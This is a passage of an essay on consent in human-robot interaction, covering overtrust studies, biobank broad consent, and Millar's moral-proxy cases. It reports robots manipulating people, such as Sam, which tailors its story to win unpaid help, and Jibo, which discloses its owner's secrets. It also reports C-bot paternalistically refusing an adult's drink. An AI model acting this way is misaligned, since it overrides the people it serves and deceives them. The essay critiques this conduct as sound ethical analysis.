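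In further trials, the robot made obvious errors during the emergency itself. Some people then stopped following it, but others still went where it pointed, even when it pointed towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

This result is easy to overstate. The robot was labelled as an emergency guide and, except in the dark-room trials, pointed to a real exit. People in fires sometimes ignore a nearby exit because they know another one better, so following a guide to an unfamiliar door can be reasonable. The researchers suggested that the robot had become an authority figure. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans* lists other possibilities they considered, including that participants didn't believe they were in danger, were being polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to finish the experiment. Researchers can't easily settle this because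 they would have to convince people that a fire was real. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) describes an attempt to create more threatening emergencies in virtual reality.

Neither experiment provides much evidence about what happens after a robot has been in someone's home for a year. An owner who has watched her robot drop three plates may trust it less than a visitor who first saw it ten minutes ago does. Or she may have stopped paying attention because it usually gets things right.

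### Robots that explain themselves

A newer experiment tested whether a robot's explanations help people decide when to follow it. In *Who Should I Believe*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 people a video of a family healthcare robot, a talking head called Furhat. The robot tells a user to take her medicine at 4 pm, but she remembers it being due at 5 pm. In one version the robot just repeats the time, and in the other it explains that its records show a change made on an iPad through the family's shared account. Viewers imagined being the user and chose what to do.

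Of the 166 who chose one of the two times, 68% followed the robot. The explanation clearly changed what viewers thought had happened. Without it, half blamed the user's memory and 5% thought someone else had altered the schedule. With it, 22% blamed her memory and 35% suspected someone else. But 63% of those who heard the explanation followed the robot, compared with 73% of those who didn't. Wang and colleagues couldn't rule out chance as the reason for this difference, though an experiment of this size could miss a modest effect.

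Viewers' choices varied with their beliefs. Among those who blamed the user's memory, 87% followed the robot, compared with 34% of those who thought someone had altered its settings. This suggests that understanding affects decisions, but the researchers asked about the decision before the reasons, so some viewers may have picked a reason to fit their choice.

Wang and colleagues see signs of overtrust, especially because 16 of the 35 viewers who suspected a fault in the robot still took the medicine when it suggested. That is worrying if they would do the same with a drug that is dangerous at the wrong time. However, the viewers were weighing the robot's record against a fictional person's memory rather than their own, and many people would sensibly believe a written schedule over another person's memory.

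Language models may make overtrust worse. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a systematic review of research on robots that use these models, reports that they often increase both overtrust and overreliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), which covers language models more generally, suggests that this may happen because fluent language strengthens people's tendencies to accept what an automated system tells them and to attribute human qualities to it. Neither paper measures how owners respond to talking robots at home, but the explanation is plausible. An owner may assume that a robot that can discuss the history of letter-writing can also recognize a letter, and she has no easy way to tell that it lacks the skill to sort paper.

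### A robot that changes its story

Laboratory participants may comply with a robot because they trust the scientists, but passers-by in a public place haven't agreed to help anyone. Sanoubari (2018), in *A Machiavellian robot in the wild*, tested whether a robot could get more help from such people by adapting to their culture. The robot, Sam, used a little information about a person's background to change its story and the wording of its requests. People helped significantly longer when the story matched their culture. Berzuk and colleagues put the difference at nearly 30%.

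The study compared a match with a mismatch, so part of the difference may have come from people losing interest in a robot that seemed foreign to them. Still, the robot's story affected how much time people gave, and this didn't depend on their knowing that it had adapted. In *Good Robot Design or Machiavellian*, Sanoubari, Seo and colleagues (2019) write that they first saw the result as a success and then began to doubt it. The robot had effectively deceived people into working for free, and they got little in return.

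How a robot persuades people matters more to its owner than a few extra minutes of help. A household robot could gather far more information about its owner than Sam had about passers-by, including which tone of voice makes her say yes. If its maker trained it to win approval for its suggestions, it might learn to use that tone without any engineer intending it.

### Designing for informed consent

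Berzuk and colleagues propose two goals, which they call congruence and human autonomy, for designers of social robots. They don't conclude that makers should stop building these robots.

Congruence is a match between a robot's appearance and its abilities, and between what the user believes about the robot and what is true. A social robot can't achieve this completely, because it works by seeming to have feelings and understanding that it lacks. Berzuk and colleagues therefore recommend that designers be as open as possible about the pretence and try to limit it to things that matter little to the user's decision. A smile on a robot that brings the post would probably be acceptable, but closing a robot's eyes while another camera keeps recording would not, because a person might undress in front of it.

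The philosopher John Danaher considers it worse for a robot to hide an ability it has, as in that example, than to suggest one it lacks. He calls hiding an ability a kind of betrayal, because people lower their guard. Berzuk and colleagues reply that suggesting a missing ability can also do harm, because people may trust the robot too much. In the case of the letters, for instance, an owner whose robot chats about family memories while it tidies may assume that it won't throw any letters away.

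The other goal, autonomy, requires designers to look for the ways their robot influences people and to remove those that most undermine consent. They should especially avoid designs that compromise people's choice of whether to deal with the robot at all. For example, a robot that can hand over an object but can't take it back pressures a person to keep it. This advice is sensible but leaves a lot to the maker's judgement, and the maker may earn more from a robot that people find hard to refuse.

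Berzuk and colleagues test their ideas on a case in which the robot's whole purpose is to influence someone. In 2012, Shamsuddin and colleagues reported on an autistic boy who spent about 15 minutes with NAO, a small humanoid robot. He showed fewer of the behaviours associated with his autism than he did in class, and made more eye contact with the robot than with his teacher. The researchers also mentioned a risk that children might become permanently attached to robots and prefer them to people. One session with one child can't establish either a lasting benefit or this risk.

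His parents might understand an explanation of how the robot works, but he probably wouldn't, and he might tell it secrets without realising that it could pass them on. Nor could a designer remove the robot's influence over him, since the robot is there to change his behaviour. Berzuk and colleagues recommend monitoring that influence carefully and adapting safeguards to the particular child. They also worry about the parents' own consent. If the parents see the robot as something their son needs, they may feel obliged to accept whatever terms come with it. (Whether their consent can also count for him is a separate question.)

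### Persuasion or something stronger

Suppose the robot asks its owner in a warm voice whether it may clear the study, and she says yes. Whether the voice undermines her consent depends on how it influenced her.

It may have been ordinary persuasion. People agree to things every day because a friend pleads or a shop assistant is charming, and their consent is usually still valid. If a robot's charm works the same way, the owner can notice it, weigh it against her reasons for keeping the study as it is, and say no. The maker's main duty would then be honesty. A robot that promises to be careful with her papers when it can't tell them from rubbish deceives her, even if its voice is neutral. Sam's changing story would be objectionable for the same reason, and we wouldn't need a new theory of consent to explain why.

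The robot's influence might instead bypass her judgement, so that she would have said yes whatever she knew or thought about the study. Telling her more would not fix that. Berzuk and colleagues hold that a decision that wasn't really the person's own doesn't count as consent, no matter how well informed she was. The maker could not then rely on permission its robot obtained this way, and would have to change how the robot asks, perhaps by sending requests to her phone as plain text.

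An influence can work partly by instinct without bypassing judgement. A patient's consent is still valid if the surgeon's kind face helped to persuade them. Berzuk and colleagues' framework classifies the influence of technology by how strong it is and by whether people experience it as coming from outside. Strong influence that people mistake for their own wishes seems the most damaging to consent. An owner who notices that the robot's eyes are swaying them is in a much better position to refuse.

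The experiments don't show that robots can bypass people's judgement. The people on "autopilot" in Hertfordshire didn't question the robot's requests, but they may have been able to. They may have been more like the students who clicked through NameDrop's terms, who could have used their judgement but didn't. A better test would be to warn people about a particular influence, explain how it works, and see whether it still changes their decisions. If it did, even after months with the robot and with something of their own at stake, that would be much stronger evidence that robots can bypass judgement.

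Even then, the owner's original consent might still be valid. Someone who orders a robot online hasn't yet met it, so its gaze and voice can hardly have affected her decision to buy it, though a promotional video may have. The robot can more easily influence the permissions she gives once it is in her home. When it refuses her a drink and gently tells her that she has had enough, she may drop the subject. If she does so because it persuaded her, she has changed her mind and has little to complain about. But if she gives in only because she finds arguing with it unbearable, her silence is poor evidence that she agreed. She might do better to settle such matters in the morning, before a disagreement arises.

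## Handing decisions to a robot in advance

An owner who tells her robot in the morning to refuse her a third glass at night has already made the decision, and the robot only carries it out. But a household robot mostly makes choices that its owner never considered when she bought it, such as whether a particular bundle of old paper is rubbish. If the maker is right that she accepted the robot's decisions, people must be able to consent to decisions that nobody has made yet.

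### Stored tissue and unplanned research

Medical researchers have argued about this kind of consent for about twenty years, because they store human tissue without knowing what they will use it for. Suppose a hospital asks to keep a piece of a tumour removed from a patient. *Broad consent under the GDPR* explains that a donor may give three permissions in a single conversation: to take the sample and collect data about her, to store both, and to use both later in unspecified research. Barnes, Aboy and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Demonstrated Consent for Biobanking with Blockchain and Generative AI*, point out that often neither the donor nor the researchers know what the later uses will be, and consider it infeasible to contact every donor before every study because biobanks hold so many samples.

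The ethicist Mark Sheehan argued in *Can Broad Consent be Informed Consent?* (2011) that a donor's one-off agreement can still be informed. On his account, a volunteer for a drug trial needs to know its purpose and risks because she is choosing that trial, whereas a donor is choosing to let other people pick the studies. The donor needs the information relevant to that choice, which would include who picks, under what rules, and what sort of research they may pick. She doesn't need the details of each study.

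People often make choices like this. Someone who asks a friend to order for her in a restaurant has made a decision, even though she doesn't know what she will eat. If she knows the friend's tastes and has mentioned her nut allergy, she is probably well enough informed. Insisting that she read the menu first would fail to respect her autonomy, because it would take away a choice she wants to make.

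Critics reply that the missing details may be what the donor cares about most. Barnes and colleagues report the worry that donors who don't hear about each use can't decide according to their own values. Suppose a donor objects to companies profiting from human tissue, and a company later uses her sample to develop an expensive test. She understood the system but would have refused this study if asked.

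Sheehan could answer that the donor took that chance, as the diner does when her friend orders fish. This seems right if the donor realised that research she disliked was among the possibilities. If she thought the biobank worked only with charities, she was wrong about the range of studies, and so about the choice she was making. The objection therefore shows that the donor has to understand the range, including the parts she would dislike, but it doesn't defeat consent to undecided uses in general.

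Researchers often explain broad consent badly. American research rules require a broad consent form to state that nobody will tell the donor the details of later studies. *Analysis of compliance and language use in broad informed consent forms* (Anek, Dukaew and colleagues, 2026) covers 54 such forms from international clinical trials with a site at Chiang Mai University in Thailand. In 35 of them, the statement was missing or incomplete. On average, it took up 0.6% of the text, or about 13 words in a form of average length.

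If Sheehan is right, an owner who sets her robot to tidy can give informed consent without knowing about each decision it makes. This helps the maker, but the maker still has to show that the owner understood how the robot would choose and within what limits.

### Broad consent, blanket consent and refusing information

Barnes and colleagues distinguish blanket consent, which a donor gives once to unrestricted future uses of her sample, from broad consent, which she also gives once but with some restrictions. She may restrict the subject of the research, for example by allowing only research on cancer, or the restrictions may concern how studies are chosen. *'It is an entrustment'*, on genomic research in sub-Saharan Africa, counts consent as broad even if it allows research "of any kind at any time", as long as appropriate governance is in place. *Stakeholder views on informed consent models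 for future use of biological samples* gives the example of an independent ethics committee that reviews any future research.

Even professionals mix up the two types. *A Preliminary Study to Explore the Informed Consent Approach* reports that people involved in Malaysian biobanking all said they used broad consent but described something closer to blanket consent.

An owner who consents to whatever the robot decides gives blanket consent. She gives broad consent if she agrees that the robot may throw away packaging, food waste and advertising but must leave everything else on the desk. Restrictions on subject matter carry over to robots fairly easily, but committee review doesn't, because no committee could review in advance each of the thousands of tasks a robot does in a year. The maker could ask outsiders to review its rules for whole classes of decision, such as throwing things away,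 but they would approve a policy without ever seeing the individual letters the robot handles.

Sheehan's argument might also support blanket consent when someone really means to set no limits, since she then apparently knows everything about the range. But people who say "anything" rarely mean it. If the diner tells her friend to order anything at all, the friend still shouldn't order the dish with nuts. When an owner says that her robot may do whatever it likes in the study, she is probably relying on limits that she hasn't bothered to state, and the dispute returns to what those limits were.

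Medicine also reserves broad consent for fairly safe activities. Barnes and colleagues think research that intervenes in people's bodies and significantly risks their health must have study-specific consent. *Understanding Broad Consent* (Maloy and Bass, 2020) reports that the American rules that introduced broad consent in January 2019 allow it only for storing, maintaining and reusing identifiable information and samples. A later study can expose a donor's private information, but it can't physically injure her, because the tissue has already left her body. Biobanks are therefore a good precedent for consenting to later uses of a robot's recordings, a tolerable one for letting it sort recycling, and almost no precedent for letting it choose how to lift someone.

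A person can also waive her right to be informed, which differs from both broad and blanket consent. Gabriel, the trial volunteer, declined an explanation that his doctor was ready to give. Someone who gives broad consent may want to know everything, but nobody can yet tell her. An owner who doesn't open the manual may be waiving information if she knows that it contains warnings and chooses to do without them. But she waives only what the maker could have told her. If nobody knew what the robot would do with old letters, reading the manual wouldn't have warned her, so the maker can't use her failure to read it as evidence that she permitted their loss.

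Donors who give broad consent often agree not to be told about individual studies. A robot's owner can accept its decisions in advance and still be told about them later. For example, she could let the robot choose what to throw away and ask for a list every evening.

### Devices as moral proxies

Unlike the people who run a biobank, who choose studies for the sake of science, a household robot is supposed to act for its owner. That makes it more like a moral proxy, someone who makes ethically weighty decisions on another person's behalf, such as a daughter who decides about her unconscious father's treatment. An ideal proxy conveys only what the patient would want. The philosopher Jason Millar argues in *Technology as Moral Proxy* (Millar, 2015) that devices can fill the same role. He thinks designers should treat a device *as if* it were a proxy, without claiming that it has a mind, and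 ask on whose behalf it acts. His answer is that it acts for whoever chose its settings.

Millar (2016), in *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making in Robots*, develops the idea through four imaginary cases.

Jane has an implanted defibrillator, which shocks her heart when its rhythm becomes dangerous. She agreed to it almost ten years ago, and it has saved her life twice. Now she is dying of pancreatic cancer and wants it turned off. People often compare the shock to a kick from a horse, and she doesn't want to feel that at the moment of death. Her medical team has agreed not to try to restart her heart. But the physician responsible for the implant refuses to deactivate it, because he thinks this would be a kind of assisted suicide.

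The physician seems to deserve most of the blame. In Relias Media's *Experts*, an article on hospital policies for these implants, the physician Daniel Sulmasy says that clinicians may withdraw them for the same reasons as any other treatment. Still, the case shows that a device can stop acting for its user without changing. The defibrillator is doing exactly what Jane once agreed to, but it now carries out the physician's wishes.

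Sarah is in a self-driving car when a child trips and falls in front of a narrow tunnel. The car can hit the child or swerve into the rock and kill Sarah. It drives straight on, though Sarah might have preferred to die. Millar introduced this case in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma*, arguing that who decides is as important ethically as how to decide. Millar later calls it paternalistic to leave the passenger out of the decision, even if the car's programming happens to match her wishes. This is the least convincing of the four cases, because the child's life is also at stake and Sarah has no special authority over it. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, whose book Hölzer (2025) reviews in *Enter Technico*, argue that the public has to decide such cases.

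Jibo is a small talking robot that its maker advertised as a member of the family. Millar imagines that it can also help its owner impress a date, and that a man named Steve buys it mainly for this. While Steve is cooking, Jibo tells his date several very sensitive stories about him because it has calculated that this will improve his chances. Like the owner who wanted a tidy study, Steve permitted the purpose but not this way of pursuing it. He would have much the same complaint whether or not the stories worked.

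Mia is a 43-year-old alcoholic who lives alone and has broken her pelvis and arm in a fall. Her healthcare team suggests that she rent C-bot, a care robot, so that she can leave hospital early. Within a week she is asking it for more and more alcohol. One afternoon C-bot calculates that she has passed its programmed safety limit, and to her surprise it refuses to bring another drink, which she would fetch herself if she could walk properly.

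Millar regards all four as hard cases, a term he takes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In a hard case, each option is better than the other in some respects and neither is better overall. Millar thinks designers who settle such a case without asking the user repeat the mistake of doctors who, well into the twentieth century, made their patients' most personal decisions for them. His principle is that designers who automate ethical decisions must not subject users to "morally problematic paternalism".

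Mia's case may not be hard in Chang's sense, since another drink may simply be bad for her. But Millar's objection to C-bot doesn't need the case to be hard, because adults are usually entitled to make bad decisions in their own homes. A bigger weakness is the word "problematic", because designers would need some way to tell problematic paternalism from the acceptable kind. Millar admits that the principle is of limited practical help to them.

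### Default settings and the 77% poll

A user can hand over a decision without noticing. In *Technology as Moral Proxy*, Millar considers a device that starts in a default mode nobody has fully explained to its user. If the user would have chosen another setting had she known, she may not have given informed consent to the device acting for her. Millar recommends that designers leave ethically important modes off until the user explicitly turns them on.

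An alcohol limit would be easy to treat this way, since the robot could ask about it during setup. But a household robot has far more defaults than a defibrillator, and an owner who had to answer 300 questions would soon stop reading them. Some of the most important defaults, such as the robot's tendency to treat old paper as rubbish, are in the weights of its control model rather than in its settings. The maker can't offer a setting for a tendency it hasn't discovered.

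Millar supports his view of what users expect with a poll on the tunnel case. He writes that 77% of participants said engineers did not have the moral authority to decide how the car should respond. Open Roboethics' *If a death by an autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* supports this less directly, because it reports who participants thought *should* determine the car's response. The passenger was the choice of 44% and lawmakers of 33%, which together make 77%, while 12% chose manufacturers or designers. So most participants chose someone other than the engineers, but fewer than half chose the passenger, whom Millar wants to protect.

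The sample was also small and unrepresentative. Robohub's *If death by autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* (2014) describes it as a reader poll with just over 110 participants, 93 men and 20 women. Millar, who helped analyse the results, warns designers not to read too much into such polls. He holds that even if 99% of people favoured sacrificing the child, designers wouldn't be entitled to build that choice into every car.

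In Robohub's follow-up on the poll, 11% of those who wanted the car to swerve said that passengers enter an implicit "risk contract" by getting in, which is close to what the robot maker tells its customer. One participant suggested that people already make a moral choice when they buy one manufacturer's car instead of another's. Choosing a product could be a real, if crude, way of deciding in advance. A buyer who knew that one robot limits alcohol and another doesn't could choose between them. But she can't make that choice if makers don't disclose such differences, or if every robot on the market has the same limit.

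### Why a nurse may choose

*Technological Moral Proxies and the Ethical Limits of Automating Decision-Making*, Millar's doctoral thesis, sets out to separate permissible from impermissible delegation to machines. His 2016 article does so with the help of a nurse. Once a patient has agreed to a general course of treatment in intensive care, the nurse can choose among many drugs without asking about each one. This is the best comparison available to the maker, since the patient hasn't approved the individual decisions and may not understand them. Three things make the arrangement work:

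- The patient knows what the treatment is for.
- The nurse has to stay within the standard of care, which is what the profession accepts as proper treatment.
- If the course of treatment changes, someone has to go back to the patient or her proxy for consent.

A single chore usually has a known purpose. When an owner asks for a tidy study, she and the maker both know roughly what the result should look like. The robot as a whole has a much vaguer purpose, because a machine that can clean, carry and lift has no equivalent of a diagnosis to define its purpose. The nurse comparison therefore supports the permission an owner gives with each request more than any permission she gave when she bought the robot.

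No profession has yet set a standard for household robots, but for some tasks the robots could be held to an existing one. Trained carers know which ways of lifting a frail person are acceptable, and a physiotherapist could judge a robot by the same rules. Human cleaners have customs about private papers, though nobody enforces them as strictly. Medicine also has people who apply its standards. *The Heart of the Matter*, by Burton, Clayville and colleagues, points out that professionals oversee complex treatments and owe duties to the patient, whereas a device rarely has anyone appointed to mediate between it and its user.

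Going back to the owner is hardest for a robot, because it has to detect that something has changed. A nurse can see that a patient has developed a rash, but the robot in the study probably registered the bundle of letters as more waste paper, so it had no reason to stop. The maker can have the robot check with the owner on cruder triggers, such as handwriting, and the maker needs to treat its own software updates as possible changes of plan.

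On this comparison, an owner can consent in advance to the robot choosing its route through the house, the order of the rooms, and which cloth to use on the table, because these choices serve a purpose she knows and stay within what any cleaner might do. She didn't consent to the destruction of her family letters. A cleaner who destroyed them while clearing waste would have broken the customs of the job, and the robot didn't come back to ask. The cracked rib could be decided in the maker's favor. If the owner asked for help getting up and the robot used a hold that trained carers use, she had consented to its choice of hold, and even careful nurses sometimes crack ribs.

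### Delegating to an expert robot

People might also be justified in letting a robot choose because it chooses better than they do. Millar and Kerr, in *Delegation, relinquishment, and responsibility*, discuss robots that are unpredictable by design. Their main example is Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Its programmers understood the code but couldn't predict the answers. Millar and Kerr count a robot as an expert when there is strong evidence that it consistently gets better results, on average, than the average human expert on a well-defined set of tasks.

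Millar and Kerr base their argument for delegating to such robots on evidence-based medicine. If the best evidence suggests that one option is most likely to turn out well, a doctor ought to choose it. Evidence that a robot makes better decisions than doctors is therefore a reason to let the robot decide. This matters most when the robot and the doctor disagree and there is no time to compare their reasons. A doctor who overrules the robot may turn out to be right, but Millar and Kerr consider this luck, because the doctor could judge only by the two track records at the time.

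They mention a robot that is right nine times out of ten where a human is right seven times. If there are only two treatments to choose from and the errors are independent, the robot and the doctor will disagree in 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 34% of cases. The robot will be right in 27 of every 34 disagreements, or about 79%, so a doctor who always overruled it would do a lot of harm.

The calculation assumes that the doctor has no information that the robot lacks, but at home the owner often knows things the robot doesn't. She knows that the bundle on the floor came from her mother, so if she is right to tell the robot to leave it alone, she isn't right by luck. Millar and Kerr are wary of experts who claim to have "clear" evidence against a robot, since the other side usually thinks its own evidence is just as clear. But which letters are worth keeping depends largely on what the owner values,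 so she and the robot aren't competing to guess the same fact.

An expert in Millar and Kerr's sense also needs a well-defined task and an agreed way to count successes. Lifting people could qualify, and if a robot injured fewer frail people than human carers do, that record might even make up for the missing professional standard. Tidying a stranger's study doesn't qualify, at least until the robot learns what that person wants to keep. Millar's hard cases don't qualify either. If neither option is better overall, no robot can have a record of picking the better one. A person can therefore accept expert robots and still insist on deciding hard cases herself.

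People delegate to the robot because of its record. Millar and Kerr acknowledge that if a decision goes wrong, that record may be the only explanation anyone can give for relying on the robot. A patient might accept that explanation if she knew the record beforehand.

Even an excellent record doesn't show that the owner delegated any decisions to the robot. A patient may refuse the best surgeon in the country. If the maker proves that its robot lifts people more safely than any carer, it has shown that the owner would have been wise to let the robot choose the hold, but it still has to show that she agreed to this.

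### The refused drink

Millar's 2016 article includes a trial evaluation of C-bot's refusal. He asks designers to imagine a person doing the robot's job and to find out how such a person would treat the user. A home nurse may recommend drinking less during recovery, but the patient decides how much she drinks in her own home. Millar then compares four designs:

1. Experts or designers set the alcohol limit and tell the user very little about it.
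2. They set the limit and explain it in detail.
3. They explain it, and the user sets it in consultation with experts.
4. They explain it, and the user sets it or overrides it alone.

Millar concludes that only the last two are acceptable for Mia. The refusal frustrates her and could bring on withdrawal symptoms. She might fall again if she drinks, but she would run that risk with or without the robot. Millar suspects that a maker would really set such a limit to avoid liability. C-bot would then be acting as the maker's proxy while talking about Mia's safety.

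Millar also allows a safeguard in which C-bot, before serving a drink, could set Mia a task about as difficult as getting up and fetching one. If she failed, it could refuse, since a healthy person that drunk couldn't have reached the kitchen either. This ingeniously gives Mia no more than the freedom she had before her fall. It works less well for someone who could never walk to the kitchen, and who may have bought a robot so that she could do more than her body allows.

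The owner in the running example has a stronger case than Mia, who rented her robot on medical advice. Robohub's 2015 poll on Emma, the 68-year-old alcoholic, drew 325 responses and suggests that many people would agree. More than three quarters of participants said that the robot should fetch the drink at least some of the time if Emma owned it, but fewer than half did if someone else owned it. When asked directly whether ownership should matter, though, participants split evenly, so they may not have had a settled view. One participant proposed that the robot refuse once or twice and then obey. That would turn the refusal into advice, roughly what a home nurse gives.

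The features that justify the nurse's discretion are all missing here. The owner bought the robot to do chores, and nobody told her that it would also manage her drinking. Human carers at home don't usually ration alcohol. If an update added the limit, the plan changed and nobody checked with her. The robot may still have been free to refuse, but the maker can't say that she had handed this decision over.

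A maker could sell a robot that never carries alcohol, and a buyer who knew this would have little to complain about. Such a robot wouldn't be judging how much she should drink. But an owner could also choose to let the robot make that judgement. Suppose the maker explains during setup how the robot estimates drunkenness, and she chooses, for her own reasons, a setting that lets it refuse when she seems unsteady. She doesn't know on which evenings it will refuse, but she knows why it would and roughly under what conditions. Her consent then covers a decision that nobody had made when she gave it. If she later changes her mind and asks for another drink, the robot has two conflicting instructions from the same person.

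## Asking again and withdrawing consent

Some researchers think robots should ask for consent repeatedly, as they work. An owner might tell her robot in the morning to refuse her a third glass of wine, then ask for one that night. If the robot always follows her latest instruction, the morning's rule was useless, but if it always follows the earlier one, she can't change her mind in her own home. Nothing she agreed to when she bought the robot settles which instruction it should follow.

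A robot can ask its owner, "Shall I throw this away?" just before it drops a bundle of paper in the bin, for example. Her answer then concerns a particular act, as ordinary consent does. But it means little if she gives it without looking or can't realistically say no.

### Five kinds of consent from tort law

Vasanth Sarathy, Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz, who study human-robot interaction at Tufts University, take their vocabulary from the law of intentional torts, which covers deliberate wrongs such as hitting people or taking their things. In *When Exceptions are the Norm* they distinguish several kinds of consent, mostly with examples from restaurants. At home, the examples might be these:

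- **Actual consent** is a person's real willingness to let something happen. The owner says "take my plate", or pushes it away because she wants it gone.
- **Apparent consent** exists when she isn't willing but anyone would reasonably think she was. She rests some papers on the bin while she answers the phone, and the robot throws them out.
- **Presumed consent** applies when she hasn't agreed but would if asked. Rain is coming in while she is out, and the robot shuts her bedroom window.
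- **Constructive consent** can apply even while she objects. A firefighter keeps her out of her smoky kitchen although she shouts that her handbag is in there.
- **Reluctant consent** is unhappy compliance. The robot plays the radio while it washes her hair, and she hates it but only closes her eyes.

Apparent consent can protect someone from legal liability, but Sarathy and colleagues think the act is still morally wrong. A maker might claim that the owner apparently consented to the robot disposing of the letters, since they lay among waste paper. Whether that claim holds depends on whose belief has to be reasonable. If the belief only has to be reasonable for a robot that can't recognise letters, then less capable robots have more permission. It seems fairer to ask what a careful human cleaner, who would have noticed the handwriting, would have believed.

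Constructive consent is even less useful to the maker. Sarathy and colleagues call it rare and controversial. Their example is a police officer who makes a driver wait at the scene of an accident, and a household robot has no comparable official role.

One of their cases closely resembles the loss of the letters. A hospital janitor clears away a patient's empty takeaway boxes and throws out some greeting cards with them. The janitor didn't need permission to throw out the boxes but might have needed it for the cards. They add that even asking about the cards might be inappropriate, because the question would suggest that the janitor doesn't understand what they are for. Similarly, a robot that asks whether it may throw out a mother's letters protects them, but it would do better to leave them alone without asking.

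Sarathy and colleagues want researchers to work out when an act needs consent, how a robot can detect it, what to do when there is no time, and how the answers change with the robot's role. Besides yes and no, detection includes recognizing replies such as "not yet," which postpones consent, "only the newspapers," which limits it, and "stop," which may revoke consent already given. They also want robots to be able to suppress even automatic movements, such as approaching someone, when that person's consent changes.

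### What a robot would have to check

In *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, Singh (2022) argues that software agents must be carefully designed and must also act responsibly while operating. For example, before Alice's agent posts a photograph of her with friends, it needs the friends' consent as well as hers.

Singh lists nine criteria for valid consent, grouped using the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's theory of communication. The person must be capable, free from coercion, and paying attention. She must also intend her consent, express it observably, and have true and complete beliefs. The consent must meet any legal requirements, such as a minimum age, and the party receiving it must neither dominate nor mislead her.

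When a robot asks "Shall I clear this pile?", it can check that the owner answered, and perhaps that she looked at the pile, but not whether she remembers what is in it. In a later summary, Singh accepts that checking some of the criteria would take extensive dialogue with the user. The demand for complete beliefs seems too strict, since it would invalidate consent to almost any robot that learns. The criteria work better as reasons to ask another question, for instance when the owner answers without looking up.

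A recent system makes the choice between acting and asking precise, although it judges instructions and doesn't test whether consent is valid. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, has a language model estimate how likely an instruction is to be clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe. The robot then acts, asks or refuses, whichever has the lowest expected cost. Derner's main cost table is:

| | Clear | Ambiguous | Impossible | Unsafe |
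|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an instruction has an 80% chance of being clear and a 20% chance of being ambiguous. Acting has an expected loss of 0.2 × 5 = 1, asking has 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, and refusing has 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.8, so the robot asks. It would act if it were more than 5/6 (about 83%) sure that the instruction was clear. If the instruction might be unsafe rather than ambiguous, the robot would have to be about 95% sure that it was clear before acting.

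Derner tested the method on written instructions, using three small language models and no moving robot. The method carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions. On household instructions, its average penalty was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for simpler methods.

The numbers in the table represent the operator's preferences, so somebody has to choose them. A maker worried about complaints might set a low penalty for asking questions, while an owner who wants fewer interruptions might set a high one. The method also can't protect letters that the model wrongly classifies as rubbish with high confidence, because the instruction to clear them away won't seem ambiguous enough to prompt a question.

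Haklidir avoids that problem by basing some requests for consent on the kind of act. In the proposed system, a robot always needs fresh consent before it discards things or touches a vulnerable person. If an owner has only said "keep the house tidy", the robot stops and lists the items before disposing of anything. She could then spot her letters on the list even if the robot had mistaken them for waste, provided the list described them well enough.

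For other acts, Haklidir's robot calculates a score between 0 and 1 from how irreversible the act is, how long ago the person consented, how many machines have passed on the instruction, and how vague it was. In a worked example, a patient agreed three hours ago to "daily care". Giving her medicine scores 0.495, above the threshold of 0.45, so the robot asks again. Moving her pillow scores 0.215, so the robot goes ahead. The weights on these factors are illustrative, and nobody has yet calibrated them. But it makes sense to treat consent as weaker evidence as time passes, since a patient who wanted her medicine at noon may feel sick by three.

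### Lifting someone after a fall

If the owner has fallen in her hallway and is awake and in some pain, but nothing else seems wrong, the robot should ask before it lifts her. She may want to get up by herself or wait for her son, and if she has broken a hip, moving her could make the injury worse. Asking takes a few seconds, so the robot has no good reason to presume her answer. If it picked her up without asking, the maker couldn't defend the lift by saying that she would have agreed. If she holds out her arm to the robot, she has probably agreed. If she only stares at the ceiling, the robot should call someone and ask her a question that she can answer with a nod.

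An unconscious owner can't answer, so the robot may presume that she wants help. Nearly everyone would want it to call an ambulance, but it is much less clear that she would want it to lift her onto the sofa. If the hallway is filling with smoke, it may drag her outside even if this cracks a rib. Sarathy and colleagues describe a similar case, in which someone pushes a child out of the way of a car and breaks the child's arm, and they say presumed consent would prevent liability. That reasoning would not cover a rib cracked while lifting her onto the sofa if moving her could have waited.

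Haklidir's rule about touching vulnerable people has no exception for emergencies. Taken literally, it would make the robot wait for permission from an unconscious woman. The rule needs a narrow exception for when the person can't answer and waiting would seriously harm her.

Sometimes the robot could ask, but the delay would be dangerous. Derner's method can represent this with a higher penalty for unnecessary questions. If the penalty were 5 instead of 1, the robot would act on a possibly ambiguous instruction once it was 50% sure that the instruction was clear. This is reasonable when someone shouts "get me out" in a fire. But a robot that is 95% sure the owner would accept a lift still doesn't have her permission, and outside an emergency she is entitled to refuse.

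The best time to ask a user what the robot should do if she falls is during setup, before it happens. She could tell it to help her up if she asks and, if she can't speak, to call an ambulance and not move her unless the house is on fire. The robot would then have to presume much less about what she consents to. If she has told it never to lift her, it can't presume that she consents to being lifted, though she may not have been thinking of a fire when she said it.

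A robot that touches people needs more detailed consent than a simple yes. In *PrioriTouch*, Madan, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked 98 people, many with limited mobility or other disabilities, to rate robot touch on 37 regions of the body, separately for assistance, emergencies and sympathy. For assistance, people most often accepted touch on the arms, hands and back. These ratings give a robot a cautious starting point, but they can't show what a particular person would accept.

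### Requests that people approve without thinking

A robot that asked before every act would be exhausting to own. In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) argue that home robots should often act without instructions. They cite studies in which people preferred robots that learned their habits to robots that needed constant instruction, and others that describe the ideal domestic helper as someone who sees what needs doing. But they also found that earlier methods for such robots did badly in simulation when the simulated person reacted to the robot's actions, and that some created more work than they saved. Patel and Chernova measure a mistake partly by how much effort it takes to undo. This works for a cup in the wrong cupboard, but not for a mistake that can't be undone, such as burning a letter.

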